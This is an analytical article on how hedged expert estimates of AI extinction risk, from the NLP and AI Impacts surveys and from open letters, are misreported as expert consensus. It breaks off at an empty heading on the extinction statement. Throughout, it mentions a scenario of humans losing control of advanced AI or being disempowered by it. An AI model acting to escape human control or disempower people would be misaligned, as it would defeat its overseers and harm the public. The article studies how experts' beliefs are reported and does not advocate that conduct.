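# How hedged expert statements about AI risk are reported and cited as consensus

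## What a hedge says and what a consensus is

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and many have stated their views in surveys, interviews, open letters and papers. The gravest possibility they discuss is that AI could cause human extinction or something close to it. Nobody has observed such an event, so any estimate of its chance is a judgement, and experts usually qualify it by giving a range, naming a condition or calling it a personal guess. When journalists, campaigners, companies and officials repeat the estimate in fewer words, they may drop the qualification and present a possibility that some experts take seriously as something "experts believe".

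A hedged statement in a 2022 survey became a prediction when a news site reported the result. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, on a list of contested statements. One was that it is "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems "could cause" a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" this century. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed. The news site IT-Online later reported that more than one in three "credible AI experts believe that AI will cause a nuclear-level catastrophe" this century.

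The respondents had said whether they found it plausible that such a thing could happen, not whether they expected it to. They answered on a four-point scale with no middle, under instructions to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly towards it. Sixty-four per cent leaned against finding it plausible.

### Kinds of hedge

A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim. Six kinds recur in statements about AI risk, and this invented remark contains all of them: "My own guess is that if systems keep improving at today's pace, there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2100; most of the thirty colleagues who answered my email said something similar."

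Without the personal attribution, "my own guess", a hunch starts to look like a finding. The clause beginning with "if" makes the remark a conditional forecast, and dropping it changes the number. A researcher who gives the condition an even chance, and sees no danger without it, puts the overall risk at 5 per cent, not 10. "About a 10 per cent chance" states the degree of probability, which a writer in a hurry will turn into "could" or, as in the IT-Online sentence, "will". Without the time frame, "by 2100", a risk spread over most of a century may sound imminent. "Kills most of humanity" defines the outcome, and if "catastrophe" replaces it, the reader can imagine anything from a market crash to extinction. The last hedge is the limit of the sample, thirty people who happened to reply, and without it the remark can be reported as the view of "most experts".

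In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) drew up a similar scheme for scientific findings. They distinguished certainty about numbers, extent, probability, conditions and recommendations, and added "framing", the scientist's own stance, as in "we suspect". They found that counting hedge words is a poor way to measure doubt. The count correlated with readers' ratings of a sentence's certainty at only 0.55, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation. A call for further research to establish a cause, for example, expresses a great deal of doubt without a hedge word. A sample limit such as "327 respondents" also expresses doubt, though it looks like plain fact. News reports in their data dropped the scientist's own "we suspect" more often than abstracts did, yet were less certain overall, so journalism does not always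 make findings sound more certain.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it in nearly those terms, with "similarly disastrous outcomes" as the alternative to extinction. The term is typically used this loosely, so two people who both answer "10 per cent" may have different disasters in mind. A bare p(doom) has a number and a person's name, but usually no date or condition.

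### Consensus and what resembles it

Consensus, in a sense that can be checked, means that most of a defined expert population agrees on a stated proposition, as established by some procedure. The procedure matters because experts misjudge their colleagues' views, so even a sincere report of what "everyone in the field" thinks can be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents to predict one another's answers. On average, they expected 47 per cent to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 per cent did.

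Surveys are the commonest procedure, and surveys about probabilities often report a median response, the answer in the middle when all answers are ranked. At least half of respondents gave that number or more, and at least half gave that number or less. Suppose three panels of five researchers each state a p(doom):

| Panel | Answers (per cent) | Median | Mean | Gave 10 per cent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
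| Divided | 0, 1, 5, 30, 80 | 5 | 23.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Unanimous | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| Mostly unworried | 0, 0, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.2 | none |

All three panels have a median of 5 per cent, but only the second agrees on that figure. In the first, no two people gave the same answer. If a sixth person joined them and said 30 per cent, the median would rise to 17.5 per cent, which is halfway between the two middle answers and is a figure nobody gave. The median also doesn't show how many people are worried. If a p(doom) of 10 per cent or more counts as worry, 40 per cent of the first panel are worried and nobody in the other two is.

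The panels also leave out people who did not reply. When the response rate (the share of invited people who take part) is low, a survey is more open to non-response bias, the distortion that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom the AI Impacts project invited to a survey. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined, partly because some of them told respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. If others declined for the same reason, the results lean towards researchers who accept that premise, though it is impossible to tell how far from the answers alone.

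Dietterich's complaint also concerns a possible wording effect, a change in survey answers caused by how the question is phrased. Such an effect can raise or lower agreement. Some of the NLP researchers objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues concluded from this that 36 per cent understates the share with serious concerns about AI's negative impacts. That is a fair inference about concern in general, but it doesn't support the claim that a third of the researchers expect a nuclear-scale disaster.

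A list of signatures doesn't show how many people saw the text and refused to sign, so readers can't tell what share agreed with it. Those who signed may also have different forecasts. In May 2023, many prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *VET*, an analysis of public talk about AI, Morris (2026) suggests that some of them may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk of serious harm was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that extinction might be near.

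A famous person's view is evidence of what that person thinks, and a reporter who quotes one "leading expert" determines the message by choosing whom to quote. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts P(doom) at 99 per cent, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

Experts can agree that a risk deserves attention without agreeing that it is large, as Field's own survey shows. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42 per cent agreed that artificial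 general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered the first two items, at least a fifth of them held both views. Those views are compatible, because a risk can deserve researchers' attention and still be overstated.

Opinions within the sample vary widely. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the "overstated" item averaged 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers, though the last group had at most about ten people. One respondent named the idea that AI will eventually destroy humans as the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and another named the habit of ruling catastrophe out as impossible. Field sorts the answers into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI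 as an uncontrollable agent, and suspects that sceptics often do not know the safety literature. The evidence for that suspicion is thin, because familiarity with one core concept of the field correlated with the "overstated" answer at only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who already worry about a danger are likelier to read up on it.

Despite the survey's title, Field reports no p(doom) figures from the respondents, but does report "moderate consensus", at 57 per cent, that some AIs may have a welfare people should care about. About 63 of the 1,090 people invited gave that answer, and Field concedes that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The figure is sound as a majority of volunteers, but calling it a consensus of AI experts would require much more evidence.

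### How a remark travels

A hedged statement usually starts as a remark or survey answer, then passes through a press release, a news story, a headline, a later citation and perhaps a speech. Some steps may be missing or come in a different order. The statement gets distorted because each writer tends to work from the previous version instead of the original.

Michael and colleagues shortened the NLP survey's statements themselves, before any journalist reported them. They gave each statement a short label for their charts, and respondents never saw the labels. The label for the catastrophe item, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", left out "plausible" and "this century". Another label, "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", stood for a statement about what automation could plausibly bring about "in this century", a period of up to 78 years. The survey then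 reached the press through Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of AI data from a Stanford University institute. The report's highlights included the finding that 73 per cent of respondents felt AI could "soon" lead to such change.

News stories followed on 10 April 2023. In Fortune, Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, kept "could" and "a third of researchers" in the headline but later called the respondents "Stanford researchers". Futurism credited Stanford with the survey. At Fox News, Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, reported in the body that more researchers had disagreed with the statement than agreed, but the headline omits this and the one-third figure. In the Jerusalem Post, Reich, in *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could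 spark nuclear-level disaster*, kept the fraction but broadened a specialist group to "scientists" and changed a judgement of plausibility to fear.

The word "will" seems to have come from a press release. IT-Online attributes its opening sentence to data from the company Atlas VPN, and Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* has almost the same sentence with the same credit. Further down, IT-Online quotes the survey statement with "possible" in place of "plausible". Koberg does the same, and both print "a least as bad" for "at least as bad", which suggests that they copied from an intermediate text rather than the survey. Because "possible" is weaker than "plausible", IT-Online's readers saw a weaker version of the question respondents had answered, below a summary that made the answers sound much stronger.

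By the end of the month the figure had reached a political story. Common Dreams (2023) covered a bill in the United States Congress to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, and added that 36 per cent of surveyed AI experts worry that automated systems "could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". "Surveyed" and "could" are both careful wording, but next to a bill about nuclear launches, the figure reads as if the respondents feared nuclear war itself. The survey had mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of the catastrophe's size. A legislator who quoted the number from this story in a speech could not tell from it how often others had reworded the finding.

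### The six-question check

Readers can ask six questions to find what was added to or lost from a claim as it was reported and cited: who said it, how many people in which group agreed, what outcome they forecast, how likely they thought it was, by when, and on what condition. The first two questions are about the claim of agreement, the part of a sentence that attributes a view to experts as a group. The other four are about the forecast.

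| Question | Statement and result in Michael and colleagues | Opening sentence in IT-Online |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | NLP researchers with at least two recent papers in their field's main venues | "Credible AI experts" |
| How many of whom? | 36 per cent of those who took a side, among 327 respondents from about 6,300 eligible | More than a third |
| How likely? | "Plausible" that it "could" happen; no number | It "will" happen |
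| What outcome? | Catastrophe caused by AI decisions, at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | "Nuclear-level catastrophe" caused by AI |
| By when? | This century | This century |
| On what condition? | None stated | None stated |

The date stayed the same. The likelihood changed most, from no figure to certainty, and the population grew from one specialism to experts in general. The bottom row shows a gap in the original statement. Some respondents may have assumed that governments would regulate AI and others that they would not, but the statement gave them no way to say so, so journalists can't have left out their answers.

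## "Half of AI researchers": the AI Impacts surveys

One of the most widely repeated claims of agreement about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. It comes from one question, answered by 162 people, in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Critics objected that the claim rested on too few answers, but they misjudged the response rate. A year later, a survey nearly four times as large gave almost the same result.

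### What the 2022 survey asked

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts took everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, both machine-learning conferences, and divided the names at random between this survey and another team's. It then emailed about 4,271 people whose addresses it could find. Of these, 738 replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

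AI Impacts opened the questionnaire by telling participants that many of the questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asking for their "current best guesses", a hedge that applied to every answer.

To keep the survey short, the software gave each participant a random selection of the questions, three of which concerned catastrophe. For the impact question, participants assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some participants also received one of two more direct questions. The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question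 was about the same outcome but specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither direct question included a date or a condition.

AI Impacts asked all three again in 2023 and added a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the two years:

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median / mean, 2022 (per cent) | Answers, 2023 | Median / mean, 2023 (per cent) |
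|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ("extremely bad" outcome) | 559 | 5 / 14 | 2,704 | 5 / 9 |
| General | 149 | 5 / 15.7 | 1,321 | 5 / 16.2 |
| Control | 162 | 10 / 20.5 | 661 | 10 / 19.4 |
| General, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5 / 14.4 |

The counts of 149 and 162 are right. In a Techdirt article hostile to the survey, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt got the same numbers from the raw data.

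The median answer to the direct question about AI ending or disempowering humanity was 5 per cent, but the median for the question about this happening through loss of control was 10 per cent. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways the general outcome could happen, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that the gap was due either to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Chance has looked less plausible since 2023, when much larger groups gave the same two medians. The gap is probably a wording effect, which means that a writer who wants a headline figure can have 5 or 10 per cent depending on which question they quote.

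Opinion also varied widely within each question. On the impact question, 48 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it no chance. AI Impacts printed both figures in its summary, one after the other, but the second has been cited much less often.

### How 162 answers became half a profession

AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, five of them in the New York Times. One of the five is *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay of 24 March 2023 by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology. They wrote that a survey had asked "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about AI risk. "Half of those surveyed", they wrote, saw a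 10 per cent or greater chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems".

The essay keeps the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which most later versions drop, but almost everything else in its two sentences differs from the survey. More than 700 people took part, but only 162 answered the control question, which had the median of 10 per cent. The essay's wording is closer to the general question, which 149 people answered with a median of 5 per cent. With that median, at most 74 of them, just under half, can have answered 10 per cent or more. A paper at one of two conferences was enough to receive the survey, and recipients did not have to work for a leading AI company.

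Harari and colleagues opened with an analogy in which half the engineers who built an aeroplane tell a boarding passenger that there is a 10 per cent chance it will crash and kill everyone. Those engineers have examined a particular aircraft that is about to take off, whereas the survey's respondents were guessing, with no date specified, about machines that nobody had built. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects that asking them is like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. His comparison is also open to dispute, because AI researchers in 2022 may have known more about future AI than the Wrights knew about jets. But the original analogy turns a best guess into something like a safety report. By 17 April, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) had repeated both the figure of 700 researchers and the aeroplane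 analogy.

Harris and Raskin used the figure again in "The AI Dilemma", a talk whose video Harris shared on 13 April 2023. According to Weiss-Blatt, the survey comes up three times in it. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying that "50 percent of AI researchers believe" there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". This version restores the 10 per cent and matches it with the right question, but it attributes the answer to AI researchers in general and mentions only extinction, leaving out disempowerment. BroBible's headline then dropped the 10 per cent, so the claim became that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Many of the other half would presumably agree, since anyone who gives a risk 1 per cent thinks it could happen.

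The physicist Max Tegmark, an advocate of slowing AI development, brought the claim to Time on 25 April. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, first wrote that "a recent survey showed that half of AI researchers" give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Later in the same article the survey has gone from the sentence, though a link to it remains, and the group has grown to "half of all AI researchers". Futurism quoted the earlier sentence in a news story. The six-question check shows how much had changed:

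| Question | Control question, 2022 | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | Authors at two machine-learning conferences in 2021 who replied to an email | "All AI researchers" |
| How many of whom? | About half of 162 | Half |
| How likely? | 10 per cent or more, as a best guess | At least 10 per cent |
| What outcome? | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, through loss of control | Human extinction |
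| By when? | No date | No date in the sentence |
| On what condition? | None stated | None stated |

Tegmark's article repeats the number correctly but attributes it to a larger group of people and makes the outcome narrower and more frightening. Neither the survey question nor the article gives a date for that outcome, but the omission matters more in the article. Tegmark compares AI to an asteroid on its way to Earth and argues that superintelligence is a nearer concern than most people's retirement planning, so his readers may well assume that the researchers had the next few decades in mind.

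### The fact-check and the "4 per cent response rate"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined the claim in a post subtitled "Fact-checking a widespread claim". Her central point, which Weiss-Blatt quotes, was that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt adds that the field has hundreds of thousands of researchers and calls it "quite a stretch" to get from 81 people to half of them.

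The figure of 81 may be slightly low. If exactly 81 of the 162 people had answered 10 per cent or more, the median would be halfway between the lowest of their answers and the highest of the rest. It could then equal 10 per cent only if nobody had given that answer, which is hard to believe of such a round number. Someone may have halved 162 instead of counting. The difference is probably a handful of people and doesn't affect Mitchell's objection.

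A small sample can still represent a large population if its members are drawn fairly, which is how pollsters estimate the views of millions from a thousand interviews. With 162 answers, the usual margin of error for a share of one half is about 8 percentage points either way. If the people who answered were typical of those AI Impacts invited, between 42 and 58 per cent of the invited group would have given at least 10 per cent. Counting only the 81 respondents who did so also leaves out the impact question, where 48 per cent of 559 respondents, or about 268 people, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and does not limit "extremely bad" to extinction, so its result cannot replace the other one. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a few dozen people produced the whole finding.

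Sundin made a different argument in an article that pairs well with Mitchell's in spirit but contains an error she did not make in the words quoted from her. He wrote that the control question had "a response rate of 4 percent". The division is correct:

162 ÷ 4,271 = 3.8 per cent

A response rate, however, compares the people who answered with the people who had the chance to. Most of the 4,271 would never have seen the control question even if every one of them had taken the survey, because the software showed it only to some participants. About 22 per cent of those who took part answered it (162 of 738). If all 4,271 had taken part, about 22 per cent of them, or roughly 940 people, would have received it. The comparison should therefore be:

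162 ÷ 940 = 17 per cent

This is the response rate of the survey as a whole. If AI Impacts had written twice as many versions of each question, Sundin's method would have given half the response rate, even with the same number of people answering the survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has since answered this and other criticisms in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She explains that her team deliberately sends most questions to between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents so that one survey can cover more topics. She argues that these respondents are an unbiased sample of everyone who took part because the team picks them at random. In 2023, an average of 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90 per cent.

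Her figures describe the 2023 survey and do not fit the 2022 survey exactly. In 2022, people who had taken an earlier survey received their old questions again instead of newly drawn ones. Only 311 people, 42 per cent of participants, answered either of the direct extinction questions that year, whereas in 2023 nearly everyone answered some version of one. Neither difference justifies the 4 per cent figure. However, random allocation does not correct for the 83 per cent of invited researchers who did not reply. How far their views differ from those of respondents is a separate problem, which the argument over the 4 per cent figure mostly obscured.

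Sundin also complained, fairly, that campaigners had picked the question with the higher number, but he was selective with his own evidence too. To show that researchers were more hopeful than the claim suggested, he cited the impact question, where 9 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 per cent or higher and 20 per cent did so for an extremely good one. He left out the figure from that question closest to the claim he was checking, which was that 48 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

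The 48 per cent figure later became popular with campaigners. The page of expert quotations on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that 48 per cent of respondents in a survey of 738 conference attendees gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The page is more precise than Time, because it dates the survey, names the two conferences and quotes the survey's description of the outcome. But it applies the percentage to all 738 people, when only 559 answered the question, and it omits the condition that high-level machine intelligence exists. The first error is partly the fault of AI Impacts, whose summary also says "48% of respondents" without giving the smaller number.

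### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 and wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Before the main mailing, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering it to one random group of 1,003 people and not to another. After comparing the two, it offered everyone $50.

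The new results suggest that the 2022 figures were not an accident of a small sample. The general question had 1,321 answers, up from 149, and the median was again 5 per cent, while the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2. The median on the control question stayed at 10. On the impact question, however, the share giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9. Writers who still quoted the 48 per cent after the paper appeared in January 2024 were using the older and higher of the two available figures.

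Across the four questions, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something as bad. The 51 per cent figure must come from the control question, the only one with a median of 10 per cent. So "half" was about right for one wording in both years and too high for the others.

The general question has a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which pull the mean up without moving the median. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has a page ranking people and groups by how likely they think catastrophe is. It lists machine-learning researchers by their mean, with the medians in brackets. For comparison, the list includes other dangers, such as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. With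 one bullet in six chambers, that is a 16.7 per cent chance of death, close to the mean. But at least half of those who answered the general question gave 5 per cent or less, so the roulette comparison overstates the typical researcher's estimate, although it fits the mean.

News stories in January 2024 mostly used the lower number and misdescribed it. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5 per cent the "average estimate", and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called it the "mean prediction", though the true mean was roughly three times as high. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the median sound like a joint finding. Its opening sentence also says that AI will "become uncontrollable", the cause named in the control question, whose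 median was 10 per cent. Gizmodo thus understated the estimate by pairing the general question's figure with the control question's wording, the reverse of what Harari and colleagues had done.

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that "nearly 58%" of more than 2,700 researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". In the survey, 57.8 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Semafor's wording makes this group sound more united and more convinced than it was, because the group includes both someone who answered 5 per cent and someone who answered 90. The figure is also too low for the number who thought AI "could" cause catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at least that many accepted that a bad one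 could happen.

Grace's own summary at the time was much more modest. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* quoted her remark to New Scientist that "most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity". Headline writers may have dropped the double negative because it is awkward, but it describes a median of 5 per cent well. "Most AI researchers" is still too broad, because the survey covers only authors in six venues who replied.

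One inaccuracy began in the paper. The abstract and the caption of the relevant chart say that respondents gave "at least a 10% chance", but a sentence in the body says that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent estimated "a greater than 10% chance". That wording excludes people who answered exactly 10 per cent, and there were presumably many of them. IFLScience copied the sentence, so a reader who checked the news story against the paper would have found the same wording and still come away with the wrong claim.

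"Extinction" is also narrower than what the survey asked about. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, severe disempowerment or some other extremely bad outcome. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and she suspects that extinction's share may be low. A headline saying that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction therefore goes beyond the data, even if the figure is correct.

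### Who answered, and whether it matters

The critics whom Scientific American interviewed in January 2024 were more worried about the survey's design than about its coverage. Dietterich complained about having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which is a valid objection to the impact question but not to the general and control questions, which don't make that assumption. If the assumption had inflated people's answers, the impact question should have produced the most alarming results. In 2023 it produced the mildest, with the lowest mean and the lowest share of people answering 10 per cent or more.

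Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told the magazine that the questions speculate about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI would be capable of or when. The version of the question limited to 100 years addresses the complaint about timing, and the limit made little difference to the answers. The other two complaints are harder to address, because more responses wouldn't show what kind of AI each respondent had in mind.

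Critics also objected to AI Impacts' funding. The group has received grants from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. Weiss-Blatt adds in Techdirt that its fiscal sponsor is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, to make replies more representative. Funders could still influence which questions a group thinks worth asking. But they can't easily influence how thousands of respondents answer, and the critics offer no evidence that anyone altered the results.

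Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and not an author of the earlier fact-check, ignored her invitation. She suggested that busy senior people would do the same and leave the survey to their juniors. AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69 per cent of the rate for invited researchers in general. But their opinions hardly differed. Among those who took part, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, against 57.8 per cent of all participants. Years in the field made more difference, with the share falling to 48 per cent among participants with at least 20 years in their current field.

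Mitchell also pointed out that the survey left out conferences on AI and ethics. This limits which researchers the results describe, and even a 100% response rate would not change that.

The remaining worry is that people who fear AI were keener to reply. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them had probably gone before extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, which could bias the results, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had done their first degrees in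 Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the figures.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who said they had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said the topic was a particular interest, which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

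This does less to answer the opposite suspicion, that sceptics such as Dietterich stayed away. Grace knows of a few such cases. An informal poll with only twelve replies suggested to her that opinion might explain something like 10 per cent of refusals, though she doubts it is that many. About 15,700 people with working addresses did not reply in 2023. If a tenth of them, about 1,570, were sceptics who would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the sceptics would make up 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. The median for the whole group would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which Grace reports is still 5 per cent. The share giving at least 10 per cent on the control question would fall from 51 to about 47 per cent.

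The median is therefore fairly robust, but "half" depends on one wording of the question and on a margin that could have disappeared if a modest number of sceptics who did not respond had done so. A larger number could have shifted the median too, and a 15 per cent response rate is too low to rule that out.

Even if everyone surveyed had responded, the number might depend on how people express small probabilities. In an experiment by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who did not. Grace doubts that anything so extreme affected her respondents. She argues that people who mean a tiny fraction of a per cent would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that those who have thought hardest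 about AI's social impacts give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her argument is plausible, but her team has not tested the effect of showing AI researchers such odds first, so its size among them is unknown.

Grace's best evidence, that people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, also suggests that the 5 per cent figure does not come from special knowledge of the danger. If so, "AI researchers believe" gives it more authority than it deserves. Whether such guesses can carry any weight as forecasts is a longer dispute. Grace herself calls them rough estimates and defends them for a narrower purpose, which is to show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. The surveys show this whether the share of respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more is 38 or 51 per cent.

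## Open letters: what the signatories agreed to

AI Impacts knew how many researchers it had invited to its surveys and how many had replied, but the organisers of an open letter can usually count only the people who signed. Signatories also have less choice than survey respondents, because they can only accept or refuse a text someone else wrote. Journalists and campaigners have nevertheless treated three open letters as evidence of what AI experts think.

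In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement about extinction that May. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which concerns ways of controlling the speed of AI development. The six-question check leaves similar gaps for all of them:

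| Question | Pause letter | Extinction statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | Academics, executives, writers and others | AI researchers, executives and public figures | Employees of leading AI companies |
| How many of whom? | 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023; number who declined unknown | Hundreds; number who declined unknown | 1,134 on the first day; number who declined unknown |
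| How likely? | AI "can pose" the risks | No probability | "A real risk" |
| What outcome? | Several, including loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction | AI advances beyond people's ability to understand or control it |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date |
| On what condition? | None stated | None stated | If automated research speeds up AI development |

### The pause letter

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules with independent experts, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They added that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Two months later, the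 Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) described them as "seeking a pause in AI development" but did not mention the six months or the GPT-4 threshold. Readers could easily have taken this to mean a pause on all AI work, which the signatories had ruled out.

The institute made its own claim of agreement in the letter's first sentence. It wrote that AI systems able to compete with humans "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and cited "extensive research" and an acknowledgement by "top AI labs". The research consists of twelve works, four of them books. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote one of the books, and Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted on the draft, wrote another. For the labs' acknowledgement, the institute cited two news articles about remarks by chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI said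 he was "a little bit scared", and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution.

Some of the cited authors objected that the letter had misused their work. One footnote cites twelve works, starting with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It also includes papers on current AI and on the labour market, as well as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Research on present-day harms is relevant to the letter, which mentions propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control. But citing all twelve works together makes authors with very different worries look like supporters of a single warning.

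In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the organisers denied neglecting present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and said people could work on both present and future problems. This responds to criticism of the institute's priorities but doesn't address whether the cited research supports the letter's case.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Besides the pause, the letter recommends seven policies, from watermarks on AI-generated material to liability for harm. When asked why some signatories had since hedged their support, the institute replied that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent" and that it didn't think full consensus was possible. The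 institute also admitted that people had added false names before publication. The genuine signatories were not all experts, and the institute's own selection of prominent names includes a children's author and the chief executive of Getty Images as well as professors of computer science.

### One sentence about extinction

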